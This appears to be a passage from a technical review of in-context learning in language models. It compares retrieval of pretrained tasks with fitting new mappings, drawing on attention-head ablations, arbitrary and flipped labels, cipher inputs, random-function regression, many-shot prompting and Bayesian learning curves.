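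Han, Wang and colleagues also proved that, under a version of Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov model, Bayesian predictions come close to kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows, though an error remains that depends on how far the task differs from the pretraining data. They acknowledge that kernel regression alone doesn't explain why the order of demonstrations matters or why random labels often do little harm.

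### Recognizing the labels and choosing among them

A weighted average of labels both restricts the answer to labels in the prompt and favors one of them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that specialize in each effect. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

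Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, and let $w_y$ be the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score the label $y$. The label vectors together span a small subspace. The recognition score is the length of the part of $a$ that lies in this subspace, $\|\mathrm{Proj}\,a\|$. The learning score measures how strongly that part favors the correct label $y^*$ over the others:

$$\frac{\text{average over } y' \neq y^* \text{ of } a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\|\mathrm{Proj}\,a\|}$$

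A head that promotes "positive" and "negative" equally gets a high recognition score and a learning score near zero. "Recognition" here means identifying the set of labels, which is much less than retrieving a stored mapping from reviews to labels.

The researchers then disabled the top 3% of heads on each score. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model more often gave a valid label that was wrong.

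They also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn, and disabling the learning heads then made almost no difference. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", the learning heads mattered as much as they did with ordinary labels. This second result is the best evidence that those heads use the demonstrations, because with ordinary labels a head could score well just by associating praise with the word "positive".

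Disabling the recognition heads had much less effect when the labels were arbitrary. Yang, Cho and Inoue take this as confirmation, since the new labels lie outside the subspace that defined these heads. But a head that read the label set from the prompt should work for new labels too. The result suggests that these heads are partly tied to familiar label words, and that other heads help when the labels are arbitrary.

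In a steering test, the researchers added the heads' outputs to prompts without demonstrations. On classification, vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to roughly the few-shot level, and vectors from learning heads helped less. Learning heads did better when the model had to write short movie reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed set of labels. A language model rated the reviews steered by these heads highest. Task vectors may therefore succeed on classification partly because they convey which words count as answers.

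The paper also reports that recognition heads move the hidden state toward the label subspace and learning heads rotate it within that subspace. This follows partly from how the researchers chose the heads, because the two scores they used for selection measure those same properties.

Token induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads, and disabling them also caused many invalid answers. In Yin and Steinhardt's study, the top induction heads and top function-vector heads overlapped by only 0–15%, depending on the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue say that study found a strong overlap, but they may have meant the correlation between the two scores, described earlier.

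### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Concept heads depend on meanings learned in pretraining. Some rules don't involve meaning at all:

> lamp ^ cloud ^ lamp
> fork ^ seven ^ fork
> stone ^ green ^

The answer is "stone", because the third item repeats the first. This pattern is called ABA; in ABB, the third item repeats the second. The tokens are random and differ between examples, so word associations don't help. Literal induction doesn't help either, because "stone" and "green" have not appeared before.

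*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell et al., 2025) studied how Llama3-70B solves these prompts. With two demonstrations, the model solves them 95% of the time. The paper identified three groups of heads that work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads mark the third item of each demonstration according to its role, such as "same as the first". Symbolic induction heads carry the expected role to the end of the prompt. Retrieval heads then find the token with that role in the query and copy it.

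The researchers found the first two groups by patching head outputs between ABA and ABB prompts in which the third token was the same but had a different role. If a head encodes the token's role, patching its output should change the answer from "stone" to "green". Disabling any of the three groups sharply reduced the probability of the correct answer, while disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had little effect until nearly all of them were disabled.

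Symbolic induction scores correlated strongly with function-vector scores ($r = 0.82$) but only weakly with token induction scores ($r = 0.13$). This suggests that a function vector can carry a rule about positions, not just a familiar task such as giving antonyms. The representations were not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contained some information about particular tokens.

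Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the idea directly by averaging head outputs over ten-shot prompts in Gemma 2-2B. Wessel then multiplied the resulting vector by 25 and injected it into prompts that contained only a query, such as "stone ^ green ^". Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB, while random vectors of the same size had no such effect. One vector can therefore carry a rule over arbitrary tokens, but at its natural size it raised accuracy on ABA only to 2%.

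The vector supplies the rule but doesn't contain the answer, because it is an average over prompts with different tokens. The later retrieval heads apply the rule by finding "stone" in the query. When Wessel disabled these heads, accuracy with the ABA vector fell from 86% to 13%.

### Whether the rule was already latent

Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one ABA demonstration and 99% of the time with ten. Wessel found largely the same leading heads in both cases, but their effects were up to eight times larger with ten demonstrations. Patching the circuit's outputs from a ten-shot prompt into a one-shot prompt raised accuracy to 88%. Patching the last two groups of heads into a prompt with no demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 56%.

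Some of this effect could come from copying the answer, because the two prompts shared their query tokens. Wessel therefore repeated the one-shot test using only the symbolic induction heads and a donor prompt with entirely different tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy was 83% either way. The unrelated donor produced 69% of the improvement in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The transferred signal is thus mostly abstract in Llama and only partly abstract in the smaller models.

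Wessel concludes that demonstrations amplify a circuit that was already latent. In one sense this has to be true, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Any circuit a prompt uses must therefore exist beforehand, including one that performs gradient descent. A built-in learning algorithm would also use the same heads at every prompt length and produce a stronger signal as evidence accumulated.

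The zero-shot experiment has a similar limit. It shows that the later heads can apply a rule in a prompt without demonstrations, but the patched signal came from a prompt with ten, so it doesn't show that the model had already represented ABA as a task to select. Wessel could not test the abstraction heads in this setting because they act on the third item of a demonstration, and the zero-shot prompt had no demonstrations.

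The circuit may choose between two stored rules, "repeat the first item" and "repeat the second", both common patterns in text, or it may be a more general procedure that records whatever relation the demonstrations share. Wessel's check on a second task gives the general procedure some support. In Gemma, the same two heads led the induction and retrieval stages when the prompts showed letter sequences, such as "a b c" becoming "a b d", although different heads did most of the abstraction. But pretraining text also contains alphabetical order, so this test too uses relations the model had already learned.

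## Which account better predicts behavior on novel tasks?

Capitals, antonyms and alphabetical order all appear in pretraining text, so a model that can only retrieve tasks should do about as well on these as a model that can also learn tasks. The two accounts predict increasingly different results as tasks become less like that text. Labels are the easiest part of a task to change, but researchers have since also changed the inputs, the function that connects inputs to outputs, and even the meanings of words.

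Retrieval can explain some of these cases if it includes composition, in which a model might combine familiar operations in a new way, like the sort-and-label procedure suggested earlier for invented labels. Composition predicts success as long as every part is familiar, whereas retrieval of complete tasks should fail on any new mapping. Implicit optimization doesn't need familiar parts, only an inner model that can express the mapping.

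### Random and flipped labels

Min and colleagues gave each demonstration a label drawn at random from the task's usual labels. They tested 12 models on 26 datasets, mostly with 16 demonstrations, and accuracy fell by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct labels. Retrieval predicts this small drop, since randomly labeled demonstrations still show the topic and the set of possible answers. Optimization from scratch predicts accuracy near chance, because random labels have no relationship to the inputs for it to learn. But an optimizer that starts from a good pretrained predictor would also lose little accuracy if 16 noisy examples changed it only slightly.

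Pan and colleagues pointed out that most of those models had at most 13 billion weights. In their experiments, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 points after eight randomly labeled demonstrations. Increasing model size improved performance more with correct labels than with random ones.

Flipped labels are a harder test because they contradict what the model already knows. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts for models from the GPT-3 and PaLM families, then scored the answers against the original labels. The accuracy of small models stayed about the same. The accuracy of code-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90% to 22.5% when they flipped every label. On a two-way choice, this means the model followed the flipped labels 77.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the original labels.

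Retrieval of complete tasks explains the small models' behavior. It can explain that of the large models only if they had stored reversed versions of sentiment classification and the other tasks. Composition doesn't require stored reversed tasks, because "give the opposite of the usual answer" combines two familiar operations. Implicit optimization doesn't require them either, because an optimizer would fit the new labels.

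Partly flipped prompts could separate these explanations better. Suppose 8 of 32 demonstrations have flipped labels. If the model chooses between the ordinary and flipped sentiment tasks described earlier, where labels are 90% reliable, the other 24 demonstrations outweigh the flipped ones by $9^{16}$ to 1, so it gives the ordinary label a probability of 0.90. A predictor fitted to the label frequencies gives it 0.75. As the flipped share rises, the task-choosing model's probability stays flat until the share nears one half, then drops suddenly, while the fitted predictor's probability falls in a straight line. Accuracy would not distinguish the two, because both give the ordinary label the higher probability until about half the labels are flipped. The nearly straight line that Yan and colleagues saw when they mixed statements from two personas looks more like the fitted predictor.

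Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, examined models' probabilities as well as their accuracy. The probabilities almost always depended on the labels in the prompt. Models also learned to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a task whose data could not have been in pretraining. But when the labels went against a model's ordinary preferences, more demonstrations did not fully remove those preferences. An ideal Bayesian that gave such a task some prior probability would eventually overcome them, as would gradient descent run to convergence, but an optimizer with too few layers to converge might not.

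### Labels without meaning

Arbitrary labels, like "zib" for fruit, avoid a conflict with pretraining. In Pan and colleagues' tests with 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B were about as accurate with digit labels as with the correct ordinary words.

In the same experiments, digits and letters worked better as labels than symbols such as "@", though all three are equally arbitrary. Accuracy also rose faster with model size and the number of demonstrations on sentiment classification than on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Composition predicts this difference between tasks if models have a clearer concept of praise than of entailment. An inner model fitted to pretrained features predicts it too, because it can easily separate only the classes that those features already separate.

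If retrieval and learning are distinct abilities, training might improve one while weakening the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both in saved checkpoints of models such as Pythia and OLMo-7B, using random labels to test retrieval and symbols to test learning. In some models the two scores moved in opposite directions between checkpoints more than half the time, which the team calls competition. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated noisy scores would do so about half the time. More usefully, the team combined the checkpoint best at retrieval with the one best at learning. Two small models combined this way outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights, which suggests that the abilities are at least partly separable.

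In the GPT-3 generation, learning arbitrary labels seemed to require a very large model. Newer models can do it with far fewer weights. Gao and Gao traced the circuit for invented labels in models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and Gemma 2-2B reached 99% on the ABA rule over random tokens. Because models now commonly succeed with arbitrary labels, a demanding test has to change more than the label.

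### Inputs in cipher

A prompt with invented labels still contains readable movie reviews, so a model can guess that the task is probably to classify sentiment. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) changes the inputs instead. Its reversible cipher uses a fixed random mapping to replace a share of the vocabulary with other tokens of similar frequency, so "love" might become "today" everywhere. In the irreversible version, each occurrence of "love" is replaced with a newly drawn random token.

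Both versions scramble the same words, so a model can retrieve the same information from the intact words in either one. Only the reversible cipher has a consistent pattern to learn, so the accuracy gap between the two versions measures how much the model gains from that pattern. The table gives this gap in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Vocabulary replaced | 5 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
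|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (sentiment) | 60% | 4.7 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50% | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| HellaSwag (choose an ending) | 30% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande (resolve a pronoun) | 10% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

On Amazon reviews with 50 demonstrations, accuracy was 82.6% with the reversible cipher and 72.5% with the irreversible one. Retrieval alone would produce no gap, so the sentiment results are strong evidence of learning. On the other two datasets, the gap was close to zero for this model. With 20 demonstrations, Gemma 2 gained nothing on either dataset, but Qwen2.5 gained 9.5 points on HellaSwag.

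However, a model can show a gap without working out that "today" stands for "love", just by learning that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive. Fang and colleagues made this easier by preferring demonstrations that contained the query's substituted words. That preference would also help a model that copies from demonstrations sharing words with the query.

This shortcut would help little on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the answer is one of several listed options and no particular word goes with it. That may be why the gaps there are small, though the lower share of replaced words could also explain them. The result for Qwen2.5 suggests that some models do more than associate words with labels. Fang and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to its middle layers to see which words the activations there resembled. They describe the signs that models recover the original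 words as promising but weak.

The gap was largest when the cipher replaced 40% to 60% of the vocabulary. If the cipher replaces few words, the model has little to learn, and if it replaces many, the model has too few intact words to work from. This dependence on familiar words is consistent with composition, but a fitted classifier would also need some usable features. Unlike accuracy with arbitrary labels, the gap did not grow with scale, because Llama 3.1 70B outperformed the 8B model by similar amounts under both ciphers. If the two tests measured one general capacity for fitting new mappings, the gap should have grown too.

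### Functions drawn at random

Numerical tasks can be more clearly novel. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. A kernel sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree, and so how smooth the functions are. The models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, received up to 49 noisy input-output pairs as text and predicted the output for a new input. They can't have stored these functions, because no training text could list them.

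The team compared the models with two references. One copies the label of the nearest demonstration. The other is regression with the Gaussian process itself, which predicts

$$\hat y = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$y$ is the vector of labels in the prompt, $K$ is the matrix of kernel similarities between demonstrations, $k_*$ is the vector of their similarities to the query, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise variance. With the right kernel, the formula gives the Bayesian answer, and gradient descent on the matching loss converges to the same answer, as it does in ridge regression.

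The models' errors approached the Gaussian process reference as demonstrations accumulated and stayed well below the nearest-neighbor error. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. A model that relied on familiar shapes such as lines and waves should have kept a large error on the most jagged functions. The result is consistent with optimization, but also with any other good method of regression.

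Beating nearest-neighbor copying is weak evidence that a model has captured a function's shape, because copying a label also copies its noise. Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. At those settings, copying gives an average error of about 0.036 even if the neighbor sits exactly at the query. Always answering zero, the mean of the prior, gives the same error. Even perfect predictions of the function would be off by about 0.025 on average, because the test outputs are noisy. A model could therefore beat nearest-neighbor copying just by averaging labels.

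Closeness to the Gaussian process is better evidence, but that reference isn't exact either. On some functions, the language models had lower errors than the Gaussian process after a few demonstrations, which could not happen on average if the Gaussian process were optimal. The models were also about as accurate with four-dimensional inputs as with one-dimensional ones. The team finds this impressive, but it might also mean that much of the error was noise that no method could remove, since 49 points are spread thinly over four dimensions.

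Gradient descent with a smooth kernel fits the smooth components of these functions first. If the loss is 100 times steeper along a smooth component than along a jagged one, a step size that fits the smooth component in one step fits only 3% of the jagged one after three steps. So a network that takes only a few plain gradient steps should also produce predictions that are too smooth.

Akata and colleagues found the opposite bias on one-dimensional functions, where the models' predictions were most probable under the roughest of several kernels. But the method favors rough kernels, and it made even predictions from a smooth Gaussian process look rough. After the team corrected for this, some of the language models' predictions fitted smoother kernels better, though they still favored functions that vary over short distances. With three or four input dimensions, the smoothest kernel fitted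 best even without the correction. So there is no clear sign of the excess smoothness that a few gradient steps would cause, but the measurement is too biased to rule it out.

### Familiar words in new positions

A prompt can also give ordinary words a new structure. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a hidden grid or line. For a grid, the model saw a long sequence in which each word was followed by one of its neighbors, without coordinates. Earlier work had shown that a model's hidden states come to reflect such a layout, with neighboring words represented closer together. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, then tested whether the models could use the layout.

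After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two rows below it. The model had to apply the rule to a word not used in the examples. Composition and optimization both predict success if the model represents the layout accurately. Composition predicts it because "two rows down" is a familiar idea. Optimization predicts it because the rule adds the same shift to every word's position, and a simple inner model could fit a constant shift from very few examples.

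The models mostly failed. Their best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid with rules of one or two steps. That figure overstates their success on the one-step rule, because choosing any word that had appeared next to the query in the walk would score 33%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was much higher, above 75% for some models. So the models could infer the rule from stated coordinates, but not from a layout they had learned only from the walk.

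The problem may be related to the hidden states, which represented the grid less accurately when the same words appeared in the rule's examples than when they appeared in the walk. In a related test, models could continue a walk correctly when the next word followed immediately, but they again struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply in a new turn, even though their hidden states represented the layout equally well in both cases.

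This is a problem for the idea that the forward pass fits a predictor to whatever features the network has formed. It doesn't refute the idea, because an inner optimizer working at the example tokens may never have received usable coordinates. The same explanation could apply to failures on composition tasks.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did much better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the hidden structure, they usually recognized a grid.

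Those models date from 2025, and newer ones seem better at building on earlier experience. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. These models learned from practice rather than from demonstrations. A model that reasons in words can also write down a lesson and reread it, so such gains reveal little about what happens within one forward pass.

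### Invented laws and fictional manuals

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the tasks furthest from pretraining. Their benchmark, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents that experts invented, altered or took from obscure sources. A document might describe the legal system of a fictional country or the software commands of an imaginary drone company. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it could not have retrieved the answers. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a separate run reported in *From Context to Skills* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved 21.1%.

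Dou and colleagues describe their test in terms close to composition, with the model applying its own reasoning to new knowledge. Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks that required working out laws from data or acting in a simulated environment. Composition might explain this, since applying a stated rule needs only familiar reasoning, while an unstated law has to be inferred. But finding a law in data can't be the whole difficulty, because GPT-5.1's scores differed within this category. It solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, more than its average for the whole benchmark, and only 16.8% of those on observational data.

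Models can also score low on CL-bench after learning a fair amount from the documents. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a list, which has 16.6 requirements on average. An answer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 17% of the time. About a third or more of each model's failures also included a formatting error, which has nothing to do with learning new knowledge.

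Most of CL-bench doesn't involve learning from examples. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced thousands of the benchmark's requirements to their origins and found that 71.6% came from explicit statements in the task or document and only 2.0% from implicit examples. CL-bench is therefore mainly a test of reading and following unfamiliar rules. Its low scores suggest that models may use new information poorly, but they don't show whether models retrieve a task or fit one to demonstrations.

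The same holds for *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark built from chats, logs and personal records. Removing the context brought scores close to zero. At the benchmark's release, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of the tasks and the average was 13.8%. In *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026), Qi, Hu and colleagues tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna, which averaged 14.6% when they answered directly. These models still met about 70% of the individual requirements.

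Many of the models' failures came from missing something the user had said. In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation. When Qi and colleagues had the models first list what the request required and what they needed to find in the context, then check their drafts against that list, the average rose to 21.0%. The weights stayed the same and the prompts contained no demonstrations from other tasks, so the gain came from better use of information already in the context.

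### How new is a novel task?

No experiment on a pretrained language model can guarantee that a task is new in every respect. Arbitrary labels may only trigger a familiar procedure. The private messages Kossen and colleagues used were new to the model, but telling two writers apart by style is a familiar kind of problem.

The retrieval account is harder to test if it allows models to combine known operations, because it can then explain any success after the fact. Every computable mapping can be written as a program made of simple operations, and a model trained on a lot of code has learned those operations. To test the account, researchers have to specify the operations in advance and predict which combinations will fail. They can do this with small transformers whose training data they control, but not easily with a model trained on trillions of words.

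A more practical question is how much information the prompt must add to what the model has already learned. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

| Test | What pretraining can supply | What the prompt must add |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented labels | The two classes | 1 bit: which label goes with which class |
| ABA or ABB | Both patterns | 1 bit: which pattern applies |
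| Ciphered review, using the shortcut | The idea of sentiment | About 1 bit per word: positive or negative |
| Ciphered review, fully decoded | The words' meanings | More than 10 bits per word, with thousands of candidates |
| 16 words on a square grid | Grids and directions | About 41 bits: the arrangement, ignoring rotations and reflections |

Models do best on the tests that require very little information from the prompt. A model that already has the concepts of fruit and tool needs only one more bit to answer "zib" for an apple, and choosing between two options is close to retrieval. The grid requires far more information, and most models fail on it. But the amount of information can't be the only obstacle, because models do much better when they are given the coordinates, which contain just as much. Models have particular trouble when they must assemble the information from many indirect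 clues and then use it elsewhere in the prompt.

Random functions are the best case for learning in a stronger sense, because no short list of options contains them. Even so, success on them doesn't show that a model uses gradient descent. The Gaussian process prediction is a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, and a model could approximate it by copying from several similar demonstrations at once. Akata and colleagues drew demonstrations and queries from the same range, 0 to 29, where copying and fitting give similar answers. Outside that range, the answers can differ greatly. If the demonstrations follow $y = 2x$ for inputs up to 29, a fitted line predicts 80 at an input of 40, while a weighted average of the labels can't exceed 58. A correct answer there would rule out simple copying, but the model might still have recognized a straight line instead of learning a new function.

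## Which account better predicts behavior with many demonstrations?

The retrieval account predicts that performance will plateau quickly as demonstrations are added, while the fitting account predicts that it will improve more slowly but for longer, as in the urn problem. If each demonstration rules out half of the remaining tasks, 20 demonstrations are enough to pick one task out of a million.

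The two accounts are harder to tell apart on real prompts. Fitting also levels off eventually, so a plateau doesn't prove retrieval. Accuracy can also keep rising without fitting, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a near-copy of the query.

### From ten demonstrations to thousands

GPT-3's short context fit only 10 to 100 demonstrations on most tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read up to a million tokens. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used that space to give it hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and found large gains on many kinds of task. With about 1,000 translation examples, Gemini outperformed Google Translate in Kurdish and Tamil, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds of examples in prompts can significantly boost LLM performance, study finds*.

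Two of the team's other results bear more directly on the dispute. With enough demonstrations, accuracy on flipped sentiment labels approached accuracy on the ordinary ones. This weakens the earlier finding of Kossen, Gal and Rainforth that models never fully overcome their ordinary preferences. In another task, which required tracking whether a binary sequence had so far contained an odd or even number of 1s, Gemini kept improving up to 8,192 examples. A few examples are enough to identify that rule, so a model that had stored it and could apply it should have stopped improving almost at once. The slow improvement looks more like learning than retrieval, as does the cipher gap on sentiment, which was still growing at 50 demonstrations.

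Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested smaller open models in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. The models classified short texts from five datasets, each with between 6 and 151 categories. With 1,000 demonstrations instead of 10, a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context was 36.8 percentage points more accurate on average.

Much of that gain may come from the prompt covering more of the labels. One of the datasets, Banking-77, has 77 types of customer request. If all types were equally common, 10 random demonstrations would cover about 12% of them, 100 would cover 73%, and 300 would cover 98%. Any account predicts improvement while added demonstrations still introduce new categories. The stronger models that Bertsch and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, leveled off fairly early on the dataset with 151 categories, and part of their gain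 came from giving fewer invalid labels.

### How much comes from similar demonstrations?

If models copy from demonstrations similar to the query, selecting similar ones in advance should help most when the prompt is short. On Banking-77, selecting demonstrations by word overlap with the query beat random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500, since that many random demonstrations already include many similar ones. The gap would also shrink if models fitted a rule to the demonstrations, so Bertsch and colleagues ran a more direct test.

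The researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks. Each block could attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt, while the query could attend to everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 demonstrations recovered 95% of the accuracy of full attention, but accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten. The researchers concluded that a long prompt helps mainly by giving the query more relevant examples, rather than by letting the model work out a better boundary between categories.

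Bertsch and colleagues call this retrieval, but the model is retrieving demonstrations from the prompt, not tasks from pretraining. The result therefore supports copying more than task retrieval. It is also consistent with a single gradient step, which adds up a separate contribution from each demonstration when it reaches the query. Function vectors are also roughly weighted sums of contributions from single demonstrations, at least in prompts of up to 20 shots. Several gradient steps are harder to reconcile with the result, because each demonstration's error would have to reflect all the others. But despite the restriction, information can travel two blocks further with every layer, so distant demonstrations could still influence one another indirectly.

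Pure copying doesn't easily explain another of their results. Random reordering changed less than half as many predictions with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10, but sorting the demonstrations by label was much more harmful. With 1,169 demonstrations, sorting lowered accuracy on the 151-category dataset by 25.7 points. Neither arrangement should much affect a model that compares the query with each demonstration separately. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model needs examples with different labels close together to represent each example well. Gradient descent that takes examples one at a time also tends to do badly on sorted data, because the final updates shift the weights toward the last categories.

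*Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns these findings into a practical method that retrieves a few stored groups of demonstrations for each query. On average, it keeps more than 95% of the best method's accuracy.

### Tasks that need all the examples

Sorting short texts is an especially easy task for a copier, because similar requests usually have the same label. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, therefore compared a wider range of tasks. At each of seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations least similar to the query or the 10% most similar. They then averaged the ratio of the two scores:

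$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score without the least similar}}{\text{score without the most similar}}$$

The sample learning ratio is a model's accuracy without the least similar examples divided by its accuracy without the most similar ones. If those accuracies are 80% and 64%, the ratio is 1.25, and the model depends on similar examples. Classification tasks had high ratios. Their ratios stayed higher than those of other tasks even when the team replaced similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels can't explain the result. Math problems, news summaries and most symbolic puzzles had ratios close to 1.

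Zou and colleagues used these ratios to build a benchmark with five tasks that depend on similar examples and 11 that they describe as requiring all the examples. The best of the 12 models they tested handled the first group well up to 64,000 tokens. On the second group, many models got much worse at 16,000 tokens, and every model declined between 32,000 and 128,000.

However, a ratio near 1 is ambiguous. A model that scores 60% whichever examples are missing may be learning a little from all of them or using none of them. On science and symbolic reasoning, more demonstrations brought no consistent improvement, so for some of those tasks it is simpler to conclude that the model isn't using them. Summarization gives better evidence of learning from the whole set, since most models improved with longer prompts. Even there, the demonstrations may mainly convey the expected length and style of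 a summary, which almost any one of them would show.

### Demonstrations with worked solutions

Copying an answer from a similar problem rarely works in mathematics. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations that included both reasoning and answers. With more demonstrations, models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, such as Llama 3.3 70B, improved erratically and often got worse, while models that write out their reasoning first, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, usually improved. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry from 66.2% to 73.1% and shortened its reasoning by 24%.

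Averaged over five models, the examples most similar to the query worked better than the least similar ones on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they worked worse than both the least similar examples and examples not selected for similarity. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods. These results are good evidence that the gains on those three tasks did not come from matching surface features.

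On reasoning tasks, accuracy also varied more across five random orders of the demonstrations as their number rose, whereas it varied less in classification. When Chung and colleagues ordered the demonstrations so that consecutive problems were conceptually close, accuracy rose by up to 5.4 points on one math task with 64 demonstrations. They regard this as learning at test time, with the prompt as a curriculum.

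The results fit that description but, like the board-game results, reveal little about what happens within one forward pass. When the team turned off the reasoning phase, Qwen3-14B scored only 65.8% on geometry with the same 128 demonstrations. The methods also appear in pretraining text, so the demonstrations may help the model choose a familiar method rather than teach it a new one.

More demonstrations can also hurt performance. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on math problems rose and then fell with more examples, dropping sharply beyond 900 in two Qwen2.5 models built for million-token contexts. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites earlier work in which the longest prompt was not always the best. Neither account predicts a decline when every example is correct. The decline more likely comes from models' difficulty in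 using very long contexts, which can hide what the demonstrations would otherwise contribute.

### Bayesian learning curves

A defender of retrieval can reply that slow improvement only means slow evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, worked out the learning curve of an ideal Bayesian that chooses among a fixed set of tasks. In its simplified form, the expected probability of the right answer after $n$ demonstrations is

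$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior of the correct task, and $P_+$ is the probability that this task assigns to the right answer. $\rho_-$ and $P_-$ are the same quantities for the rival tasks, and $K$ measures how much evidence one demonstration supplies. With $K = 1$, $P_+ = 0.9$, $P_- = 0.1$ and $\rho_+ = 0.001$, the formula reproduces the earlier table for flipped sentiment labels, where the two tasks reach even odds after about three demonstrations. With $K = 0.1$, reaching even odds takes about 31 demonstrations. In both cases the curve levels off at $P_+$, as retrieval predicts.

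Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small networks trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset with five concepts. They fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The formula's normalized error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and more for two other formulas. The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five concepts, as in the training data.

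On seven Gemma and Llama models, the advantage disappeared. All four formulas had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. GINC suits the Bayesian formula because its documents come from a short list of concepts. A power law is closer to what fitting predicts for a new task, such as a new urn. The errors are too close for these curves to favor either account. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

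Bigelow and colleagues use a different formula, in which evidence accumulates more slowly as the prompt grows. If $c$ is the behavior that the demonstrations show and $c'$ is the alternative, then after $N$ demonstrations

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the log prior odds, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ is the discount. With $\alpha = 0$, every demonstration counts equally, as in the simplest Bayesian model. In the flipped-sentiment example, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the number of demonstrations needed for even odds from about 3 to about 10. If the flipped task were a thousand times rarer, the number would rise from about 6 to about 40, so the discount adds a much longer delay when the prior is low.

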